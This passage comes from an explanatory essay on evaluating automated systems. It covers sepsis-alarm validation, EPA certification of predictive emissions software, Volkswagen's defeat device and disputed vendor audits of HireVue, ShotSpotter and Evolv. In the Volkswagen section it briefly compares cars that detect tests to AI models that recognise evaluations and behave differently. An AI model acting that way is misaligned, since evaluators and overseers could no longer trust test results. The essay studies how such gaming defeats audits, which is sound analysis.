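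Researchers also need a reference standard for the slides that nobody flags. Doctors don't usually take a tissue sample from a woman whose smear looks normal to both the specialist and the machine, so a lesion that both missed is recorded as a correct negative. Unless the researchers follow up a random sample of these women, they will overestimate sensitivity.

Approval for rescreening was not evidence that a machine could safely choose what the first reader sees, a job that later products took on. One approved in 2004 selects 22 areas of a slide for a technician, who screens the whole slide only if some of the cells are abnormal. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, summarise the evidence as showing that computer-assisted screening performs as well as manual screening, though results vary. They simulated 198 scenarios with different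 costs and detection rates to find where it would pay for itself. The savings they describe would come from technicians screening slides faster, which is a different benefit from finding lesions that people miss.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a traditional statistical method, rather than a neural network. Every 15 minutes, the software multiplied each fact about a patient by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score between 0 and 100.

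Epic's documentation reported figures from 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis will have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so most of a model's alarms can be false even if its AUC is excellent.

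In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the sepsis model. It was an external validation, meaning a test on patients from a hospital that had supplied no data for building the model. Across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, it raised an alarm in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. A patient with no alarm had a 95 percent chance of not having sepsis, compared with 93 percent for all patients.

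Doctors had also recognised many of the cases the model caught. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alarm. This comparison with ordinary care is the most useful part of the study, because even a correct alarm changes nothing if a doctor is already treating the patient.

Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company said Michigan's threshold was fairly low, suited to a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers could see the full formula. Epic was right about false alarms, but Michigan's threshold was within the range the company had suggested, and with a higher one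 the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Much of the disagreement was about the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the bill later lists sepsis. The model then appears to have predicted the illness when it had partly detected the doctor's suspicion.

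In external tests of the first model, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, with the alarm set to a threshold that Epic recommended. The alarm went off at some point in 41 percent of the visits with sepsis. When they counted only a six-hour window, its sensitivity was 14.7 percent and its specificity was 95.3 percent.

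### The revised model at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many small decision trees and can be adjusted by each hospital using data from its own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

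| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Base rate | Specificity | Predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 20% |

This time the results supported Epic's own figures. The new model outperformed the old one at every site, and it did almost as well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. Its typical lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

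Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth than at Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct. This was true even though MetroHealth's alarm wrongly flagged 4 percent of patients without sepsis, a third of Oregon's rate. With Oregon's base rate, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. The thresholds also differed greatly, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get an alarm that performed very differently. Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold.

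The last column of the table implies a detection rate below 60 percent when all sepsis cases are counted. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. The model could not have warned anyone about these patients. They made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42 percent of all cases there. At Emory, where the exclusion removed the fewest cases, it caught about 54 percent.

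The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The table counts a detection if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold, even days earlier. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores, and each was another chance of a false alarm. When each score was judged by whether sepsis developed in the next four hours, specificity there was 96 percent, compared with 83 percent for whole stays. The predictive value was still only about 2 percent, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for about eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

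The reference standard remains a weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The alarms were live during the study, so an alarm could prompt those orders and then count as correct because of them. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that this effect was small. But a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as not having sepsis, and an alarm that staff wrongly ignored for that patient would count as false.

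Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

### Testing whether the alarm helps patients

The best argument for such alarms is that even an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth having. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to check each patient flagged by the original model at Michigan. The 38 checks needed to find one patient whom doctors had not treated in time would take a little over six hours. If early treatment often saved such patients, most hospitals would consider that time well spent. The calculation fails if nurses stop looking carefully because most checks turn up nothing new, or if doctors give unnecessary antibiotics to be safe. Predictive value alone can't show whether an alarm is worth having, because that depends on what staff do after it goes off.

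A randomised trial could test whether sepsis alarms help patients. Some hospitals, chosen at random, would show the alarms to staff, while the others recorded them silently. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, since a nurse who has learned from the alarms may become quicker to spot sepsis in everyone. Wong and colleagues cite a smaller trial, published by Tarabichi and others in 2022, in which alerts to doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department got antibiotics to patients sooner. Wong and colleagues did not design their own study to measure deaths.

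About 10 percent of sepsis patients at the four health systems died in hospital. If the alarm prevented one in ten of those deaths, a trial would need roughly 13,000 sepsis patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But comparing only sepsis patients could mislead, because alarms may lead doctors to test and treat more people with mild infections. Those people would then count as sepsis patients and lower the death rate even if the alarm prevented no deaths.

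Counting deaths among all patients avoids that problem but makes the same benefit much harder to detect, so each group would need about a million encounters. Randomising whole hospitals would raise the number further. MetroHealth alone recorded nearly 104,000 encounters in just over a year, so a few dozen large hospitals could run the trial. Hospitals still using the original model could draw lots for their upgrade dates, but this would only compare the new alarm with the old one, not show whether either is better than having no alarm.

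## Emissions-monitoring software tested repeatedly against instruments

Software that estimates a plant's air pollution can be checked against an instrument in the smokestack that measures the same gas at the same moment. This avoids the kind of dispute that arose over Epic's alarm, which was largely about which patients really had sepsis. The check still works when operators act on the estimate. If an operator sees a high figure and turns down the burner, the instrument records the fall, and an accurate estimate will fall too. Vendors began selling neural networks for this job in the early 1990s, and American regulators have made plants test them against instruments ever since.

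### Estimating stack gas from temperatures and flows

Boilers and gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. A conventional monitor continuously draws gas from the stack and analyses it. Havener and Terhune (1993) reported in *Implementation of a Software CEM for NOx Emissions Monitoring* that such a monitor typically cost $150,000 to $300,000 initially and that its delicate instruments needed frequent recalibration. Havener worked for Pavilion Technologies, which sold a software alternative, and Terhune worked for its customer Eastman Chemical, so both had a reason to stress the expense.

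A predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) estimates a plant's NOx emissions from readings the plant already takes, such as fuel flow, air temperature and load. Engineers have written formulas for this since 1973, according to *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023). Pavilion trained a neural network instead. At Eastman's plant in Batesville, Arkansas, engineers ran a boiler at many different rates over five days and measured its stack gas with instruments in a trailer. They then trained the network to predict those measurements from the plant's own sensor readings. *NOX Predictive Emissions Monitoring System at a TMP Mill* (Euhus and Blau, 2000) describes a similar procedure at a newsprint mill in Washington State.

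A network that relies on many sensors can give wrong results when one fails. Pavilion's patent, *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation*, therefore adds a second network that identifies faulty sensors and replaces their readings. This does not protect against a change in the boiler itself. A worn burner may produce more NOx at the same temperatures and flows, and the software will keep reporting the old figure from correct sensor readings until someone measures the stack gas.

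### How regulators came to accept the software

Regulators had resisted earlier estimation methods, which Havener and Terhune agreed were not accurate enough. Pavilion and Eastman developed their system and obtained a permit for it within 60 days. Arkansas based its requirements on the existing federal ones for hardware monitors (Reinermann and Keeler, *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, 1995), so Pavilion did not choose the criteria for success.

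Industry and regulators then had to decide how long a test should last. The federal acid rain programme required software to be compared with an instrument for 30 days. Texas considered this impractical and changed the requirements so that a plant could certify its software in two or three days. In October 1994, according to *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, Pavilion, Eastman, Exxon, Dow Chemical and a Houston utility sent five proposed protocols to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose measurement specialists agreed that the software was a viable alternative to instruments.

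A three-day test in April can't show how the software performs in August heat or with wear, but repeating the test can partly make up for this. A paper mill in Evadale, Texas, installed a neural-network monitor in October 1995. Briggs, Stapper and Crow (1997), in *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler*, reported that the monitor had since passed recertification three times and was still well within the limits.

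EPA's early guidance, *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, mainly covered whether a system was acceptable around the time of installation. The plant's owner was mostly responsible for its accuracy after that. In 2009 the agency issued a binding rule, Performance Specification 16 (PS-16), for new systems that plants use to show compliance with certain federal limits.

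EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), the notice announcing the rule, records the objections. Three commenters wanted to drop the proposed quarterly audits, one of them because it considered the software inherently reliable. EPA replied that nobody had presented data to support this, and kept the audits. Others complained that the software had to be accurate to within 10 percent, while the rule for instruments doing the same job allowed 20. EPA answered that the 20 percent limit dated from the 1970s, and that in its data an overwhelming majority of installed systems could meet 10 percent repeatedly.

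This was a reasonable basis for the limit, but it does not show that most attempts to build such software succeed, because the data came from systems in use and a plant was unlikely to keep one that failed its first test. EPA relaxed the limit for cleaner plants, where errors in the reference measurement make up a larger share of the difference between that measurement and the software's estimate.

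### The relative accuracy test

EPA's current *Performance Specification 16* (2023) requires the owner to finish training the software before the certification test begins, whereas Digital repaired R1 between batches of its test orders. The owner must also state the software's operating envelope, which is the range of each input for which it is meant to work.

Testers then put a reference instrument in the stack. In a typical run, they sample the gas for at least 21 minutes, moving the probe between three points, while the software estimates the emissions. If the plant uses the software to show continual compliance with a limit, testers must do at least 27 runs, nine each at low, middle and high load. If it uses the software only to report excess emissions, nine runs are enough, three at each load. Testers may do extra runs and discard up to three, but for excess-emission systems the rule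 expressly requires them to report the discarded results.

The main score is called relative accuracy, although a lower figure is better:

relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + |confidence coefficient|) / mean reference reading × 100 percent

Each run gives a difference between the instrument's reading and the software's estimate. The confidence coefficient allows for chance variation in a small number of runs. It equals t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t is a value from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs).

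Suppose that in nine runs the instrument averages 50 parts per million (ppm), the mean difference is 2 ppm and the standard deviation is 3 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 3 / 3, or about 2.3 ppm, and the relative accuracy is (2 + 2.3) / 50, or 8.6 percent. With 25 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the coefficient would fall to 1.2 ppm and the relative accuracy to 6.5 percent. A lower percentage is better, so an owner can improve the result by doing more runs.

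EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) acknowledged an error in the published limits and listed the intended ones:

| NOx concentration during the test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10 percent |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20 percent |
| Below 10 ppm | Mean difference of 2 ppm |

The software in the example passes easily and would also have met the stricter limit for dirtier plants. But software can pass without being accurate. When a plant emits less than half of what its standard allows, the formula uses the standard in place of the mean reference reading. If the standard here were 150 ppm, software that averaged 25 ppm when the reference readings averaged 50 would score only about 18 percent. The substitution makes sense for checking whether the plant exceeds 150 ppm, but such software would give a poor estimate of how much NOx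 the plant emits.

PS-16 has a separate test for consistent errors of this kind. If the mean difference is larger than the confidence coefficient, the owner must apply a correction factor to later estimates. The 2 ppm difference in the example needs no correction after nine runs, because it is smaller than the confidence coefficient of 2.3, but it would need one after 25 runs.

Software used for continual compliance must pass two more tests. Its estimates must not vary significantly more than the instrument's readings, and must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with them. Without the correlation test and the testing at three loads, a very crude program could do well. For example, if a plant's emissions stayed near 50 ppm with a standard deviation of 3 ppm, a program that always output 50 ppm would have a relative accuracy of 4.6 percent.

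The later tests are weaker in this respect. The yearly test requires only nine runs at the normal load and no correlation test. The quarterly audit requires three measurements, and EPA has confirmed in its answers to questions that they need not cover several loads. If a program froze after certification at a very steady plant, these tests might not catch it, though the staff probably would.

The owner must also recertify the software after it fails an audit, or after a change that could significantly affect emissions, such as an ageing turbine or new pollution controls. Software certified for 80 to 100 percent load needs new tests before the owner can rely on it at 50 percent. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days after the change, whichever comes first.

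eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still lists PS-16, and plants still run the test. Dearborn Industrial Generation's *2023 Part 60 PEMS RATA Test Report* (2023) gives NOx results of 0.39, 0.21 and 0.12 ppm for three turbines in Michigan, against the limit of 2 ppm. These are small errors by any standard, but the limit is a loose one for very clean turbines. If a turbine emitted 3 ppm, software that was wrong by half would pass.

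### A turbine at an Alabama paper mill

Plants that trade pollution allowances face stricter rules than PS-16, because they must hold an allowance for each ton they emit. The Mahrt paper mill in Alabama asked EPA to approve Pavilion's software under those rules for a 25-megawatt gas turbine. The turbine also had duct burners, which burn extra fuel to make more steam. The mill proposed to add them to the approval later, after a 24-hour test. EPA (2003) refused, because a duct burner is a separate combustion device and needed a full demonstration. It approved the software conditionally, for natural gas with the duct burners off.

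That September, Pollution Online (2003) reported that the software had met the "strict acid rain rule requirements". This was true for one fuel and one way of running the turbine, and EPA had reserved the right to require more testing.

EPA's *Final Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2006) describes 889 hours of paired readings that the mill supplied from the software and a certified instrument. All three of the software's outputs passed the tests for bias and variation, but the correlations were less convincing.

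| Output | Correlation (minimum 0.8) | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| NOx concentration | 0.82 | Passed |
| NOx per unit of fuel energy | 0.78 | Recorded as passed |
| Oxygen | 0.13 | Failed, but accepted |

EPA had good reason to accept the oxygen figure. The estimates were within half a percentage point of the instrument in every hour but one, and that reading looked suspect. Oxygen also barely varied during the test, so there was little for the software to track. The 0.78 is harder to defend because it meets the minimum only if rounded to one decimal place, and the mill used this output to calculate its total emissions. The software also tended to read about 1.2 ppm high, so the mill was more likely to overstate its pollution than understate it. The software still passed the bias test, which checks only for readings that are too low.

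Because of two field studies, EPA added checks to the final approval. The mill had to audit the software every month from May to September, when ozone is worst, and vary the operating conditions between audits where feasible. These audits would expose a frozen program much sooner than three measurements at the usual load. To recertify the software, the mill needed at least 30 runs at each of three loads.

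But if the mill retrained the software on measurements from a reference method, the approval allowed it to calculate the software's accuracy from those same measurements. A neural network usually fits the data it has learned from better than new data, so this calculation would tend to overstate the software's accuracy. The next audit would be the first fair test of the retrained software.

### Sensor faults and conditions outside the training range

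A neural network will produce an estimate for any set of inputs, including conditions outside its training data. At Mahrt, the approved ranges were 16.9 to 27.1 megawatts for load and 40 to 123°F for incoming air, and other inputs had similar limits. If a reading was 5 percent or more outside its range, the mill had to discard the estimate and report a worst-case rate of 0.7 pounds of NOx per million British thermal units of fuel. It did the same during turbine startup and shutdown, and when the alarm for failed sensors went off.

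The worst-case rate was six times the deliberately high rate that EPA set for hours when the duct burners were running. Because the mill had to hold allowances for the emissions it reported, each hour without a valid estimate could cost it money. This gave it a reason to repair sensors quickly and to extend the range only after proper tests. CA, by contrast, lost nothing when conditions arose that were missing from Neugents' training data.

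To set the sensor alarm, the mill's engineers had to simulate the failure of each sensor in turn under at least four operating conditions, let the software substitute a value, and measure how far the NOx estimate moved. If any single failure moved it by more than 10 percent, the alarm had to go off whenever one sensor failed. Otherwise, the engineers combined the failure that had moved the estimate most with each of the others. If any pair moved the estimate by more than 10 percent, the alarm had to go off when two sensors failed; if none did, it had to go off when three failed. This procedure finds weaknesses before they cause a false report, though it can miss a harmful pair that does not include the worst single sensor.

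The mill also had to run the software on the same set of old readings every day and check that the result hadn't changed. This detects a corrupted or altered program, but not a worn burner, because the readings are old.

Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published a description of the product on behalf of Rockwell Automation, which by then was selling it. The description reported more than 350 installations over 22 years and "100 percent compliance". Because a plant whose software fails an audit can retrain it and test it again, "100 percent compliance" could mean that no system ever failed or that every failure was eventually corrected. The number of failed audits would be more informative.

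### Cars that recognised the test

Relying on any of these tests means assuming that the software works the same way after the testers leave. The mill had to notify regulators of its accuracy tests in advance, so its staff knew the dates. A program that reported its estimates unaltered on those days and lowered them by 10 percent at other times could have passed every test. There is no sign that anyone sold such a program, but Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

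Carmakers in the United States must certify that their vehicles meet federal emission standards, and every vehicle sold must be covered by an EPA certificate. In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen equipped certain diesel cars with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx the standard allowed.

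The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but the results did not apply to the road. Repeating the test could not have revealed this. If a car emits 90 percent of the permitted NOx in the laboratory and 20 times the limit on the road, a thousand laboratory tests will only establish the 90 percent more precisely. An honest, independent tester did not help either. EPA itself tested a few dozen in-use cars a year and found nothing wrong.

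The American missile tests over the Pacific had a similar weakness, but the difference in the Earth's gravity between the test and real use was accidental. Engineers can study an accidental difference and correct for it. Volkswagen designed its software to create a difference and to hide it whenever the software detected a test.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, commissioned the West Virginia University team that found the discrepancy. The council wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, and believed that cars sold in America would prove it. According to a timeline from the team's research centre, CAFEE (2019), the researchers tested three cars between March and May 2013, in a laboratory and on the road with portable instruments.

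Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Hills and hard acceleration can raise emissions above the laboratory level, so a modest excess would have proved little. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported high emissions from both older and newer models, which used different technologies to remove NOx, so a single faulty component was a less likely explanation.

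The road tests did not show why the emissions were high. The team submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015, the company's engineers admitted to California's air regulator, CARB, that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. Notices of violation followed two weeks later. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the university's researchers with raising the questions that led to the discovery.

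The road tests worked because Volkswagen had not programmed its cars to recognise them. A fixed road test with a published route could become as easy to recognise as the laboratory one. Evaluators face the same difficulty with AI models that can recognise tests. A week after the notices, EPA told carmakers that it might require additional tests for defeat devices. Such tests are most likely to find one if the manufacturer cannot predict what they will involve.

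## Where audits failed: scope, payment and control of the report

Volkswagen misled testers by changing how its cars behaved during tests, but an audit can mislead even when nobody interferes with the measurements. The auditor may have examined less than readers assume, or relied on records that the company collected itself. The company may also have removed parts of the auditor's report before publishing it, which can mislead readers even if every remaining sentence is true. A buyer who sees only a headline or a percentage has little chance of noticing any of these problems.

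### A review of how a hospital bought Watson

In October 2013, IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program based on IBM's Watson software. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the partners wanted the program to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer or leukaemia so that doctors could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016.

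The University of Texas System reviewed the IBM Watson project at MD Anderson, one of its hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, the project cost more than $62.1 million and the report was titled "Special Review of Procurement Procedures". The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the hospital had skirted the university system's procurement rules. A news article reproduced by MacSurfer said that Lynda Chin, who led the project, had set up agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC, most of them without competitive bidding.

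An auditor can establish all this from contracts, invoices and approvals, but whether a hospital followed purchasing rules does not show how good the program is. Finding out whether it gave good advice about leukaemia would have required a test like the Mycin team's blinded comparison.

News of the review and of the suspended project appeared in the same month, which made it easy to confuse the two. The review covered purchasing, so neither its damning findings nor the lack of medical errors among those reported showed whether Watson gave good advice.

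The bidding rules are indirectly relevant to whether a product works, because a competing bidder has the expertise and the motive to question a rival's claims. A hospital that skips the bidding loses this cheap check on the vendor's promises.

### HireVue's "representative" case

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants. In its pre-built assessments, candidates answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games. The software turns the results into scores for eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. An employer can then invite the highest-ranked candidates to an interview, reject the lowest and have a person review the rest.

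In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited the use of these assessments to hire students and other people at the start of their careers. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors disclosed that they had not examined HireVue's custom assessments, which a client can commission to predict outcomes such as sales or length of employment. They also warned that the use they had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because they had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one.

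HireVue's press release (2021) called the same case "a representative use case". It also changed the main quotation, in which ORCAA had written that "the assessments" worked as advertised, meaning the pre-built ones. HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, so the sentence seemed to cover everything the company sold. HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* did say that the assessment was pre-built and challenging, but it too used the word "representative". The company published ORCAA's report, where readers could find the limits.

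A custom HireVue assessment can learn from a client's own records, such as performance reviews, and may pick up the biases of the managers who wrote them. An audit of the pre-built assessments could not detect that, even if they were harder to get right. Passing a hard case is better evidence than passing an easy one only for other cases that are hard in the same way.

The conclusion was also narrower than an employer might think. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests, but not whether people with high scores did better work. If the reviewers mistook confidence for adaptability, software that matched their scores would still pass.

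The auditors described their method as an "extended conversation". They interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns and plan remedies. HireVue did much of the statistical testing in the report. Its main test was the American "four-fifths rule", under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass, the women's rate is about 93 percent of the men's, well above the minimum.

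The audit did uncover a problem with how HireVue's software handled short answers. The software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech or were hard to hear. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them, which closed the gap. But equal rates of human review do not show that the software scores short answers as fairly as a person would. ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had carried out the remedies.

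HireVue had begun to remove the analysis of candidates' faces before the audit, though older models kept it until their annual review. The headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) might make readers think the auditors had ended the practice. Fortune also reported that only about 20 percent of HireVue's customers used the predictive scoring.

A few months later Landers (2021), an industrial psychologist, audited HireVue's standard models against best practice in that field. A second audit with different criteria can fill gaps in the first, but only for buyers who read both closely enough to see what each covered. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined several early audits of hiring software and argued that auditing alone would not produce accountability. It proposed specific standards for what counts as an audit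 and called for regulators to enforce them.

### ShotSpotter's 97 percent

ShotSpotter uses acoustic sensors around a city to detect gunfire, and aims to alert the police within 60 seconds. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, says the system is 97 percent accurate and has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* explains that the accuracy figure is based on possible errors that customers report. The company decides which of these were real errors and catalogues them.

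SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth, a consulting firm, to audit its data for 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy rate of 97.69 percent. The title page of Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) discloses the client with the words "Prepared for: ShotSpotter".

The payment is a reason for caution, but the evidence is a bigger problem. The catalogue contains only errors that a customer noticed and reported and that the company accepted, so an auditor with no ties to the company could easily have got the same figure from it. If the sensors miss a shooting, the police will usually hear about it only if somebody calls them, and the 2022 audit cites an estimate that 88 percent of gunshot incidents go unreported to the police.

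Suppose ShotSpotter catches 800 of 1,000 shootings and raises no false alarms. Residents report 12 percent of the 200 it misses, which is 24. Even if the police pass on all 24 and the company accepts every one, the records will show 800 correct alerts and 24 errors:

accuracy = 800 / (800 + 24) = 97.1 percent

A system that missed a fifth of shootings could have the same published accuracy as ShotSpotter, though this does not mean that ShotSpotter misses that many.

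False alarms can go uncounted too. An officer who arrives at an empty street can't tell whether the alert was set off by a firework or by someone who fired a gun into the air and drove away, so the officer has no grounds to report an error.

The company has defended its figures several times. ShotSpotter (2021) denied that they came from its marketing or sales departments. In a letter answering later criticism, SoundThinking wrote that its contracts commit it to 90 percent accuracy and that it achieves 97 percent. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejected the charge that Edgeworth's audit was unreliable, and called the claim that the company was not contractually liable for false alerts "absolutely false." Liability is its best argument, because customers who can hold a vendor to a promised rate have a reason to report mistakes, though they can report only the ones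 they know about.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the methods behind the 97 percent figure did not provide "a reasonable level of scientific rigor". They objected that nobody had required ShotSpotter to document how its results change with important variables, compare results from development with those in realistic use, or repeat its tests after changing part of the method.

In May 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center published a study of Chicago police records that counted more than 40,000 "unfounded" police deployments linked to ShotSpotter. ShotSpotter commissioned Edgeworth Analytics to assess the study. Edgeworth's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021) argued that the city's dispatch data could not show whether an alert was gunfire. Chicago's inspector general also reviewed the system that year, one of two reviews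 by city oversight bodies listed in the City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems*.

Edgeworth was right that when police find nothing, it doesn't prove there was no gunfire, since gunfire does not always leave a victim, a witness or a cartridge case. But the same argument weakens the 97 percent figure, because the lack of a complaint after a police visit doesn't prove there was gunfire either.

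The police records list alerts that led to evidence, while the company's catalogue lists alerts and missed shootings that led to an accepted complaint. Suppose police find evidence of gunfire after 100 of 1,000 alerts, and customers correctly report 30 others as false. A critic can say that police confirmed only 10 percent of the alerts, and the company can say that 97 percent had no known error. The number of correct alerts could be anywhere from 100 to 970.

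To narrow that range, a city could run a field trial with a proper reference standard. Testers would fire guns into bullet traps at times and places unknown to the company, set off fireworks at other times and places, and count the alerts. Choosing a different auditor would not be enough. Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired its own evaluators, and the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) compared ShotSpotter notifications with 911 calls. An alert with no matching call could be an unreported shooting or a false alarm, so this comparison alone cannot measure accuracy either.

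Some audits of ShotSpotter examined questions other than its accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* mentions one that New York University's Policing Project carried out in 2019 at the company's request. That audit found "relatively limited privacy risks", which has no bearing on how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire.

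### The two reports on Evolv's scanner

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a walk-through scanner that it advertised as finding weapons without making people empty their pockets or take off their coats. In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested it at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* described two reports of the test. Evolv released a 25-page version in 2022, in which the scanner performed relatively well. A 52-page version stayed private until the university released it by mistake to IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry.

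The longer, private report showed that the Express scanner detected most guns but missed two micro-compact handguns. It also missed 42 percent of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The public report rated the scanner 2.84 out of 3, while the private one rated its detection of large knives 1.3 out of 3, according to an earlier BBC News article.

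These scores need not conflict. If 19 kinds of item had scored 2.92 each and large knives 1.3, the average of all 20 would be 2.84. With only 24 walk-throughs, 14 detections are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 76 percent. But a school would want to know that even a 76 percent rate would mean missing nearly one large knife in four.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which drew on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reported that Evolv had paid NCS4 for the testing, set evaluation criteria and extensively edited the public report. Another IPVM article said that Evolv executives had asked for certain results to be removed. Evolv nevertheless advertised NCS4's report as validation by a "fully independent third party".

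The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Evolv in November 2024. Ferguson (2024) summarised its two counts in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. In the first, the FTC alleged that Evolv made false and unsubstantiated claims about how well Express worked. In the second, which concerned the NCS4 report, it alleged that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

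The FTC also described a school where, in October 2022, the scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. Officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. Buyers could have learned from the NCS4 test that the scanner might miss knives, but they would also have needed false-alarm rates at each sensitivity setting to see how much fixing the problem would increase false alarms.

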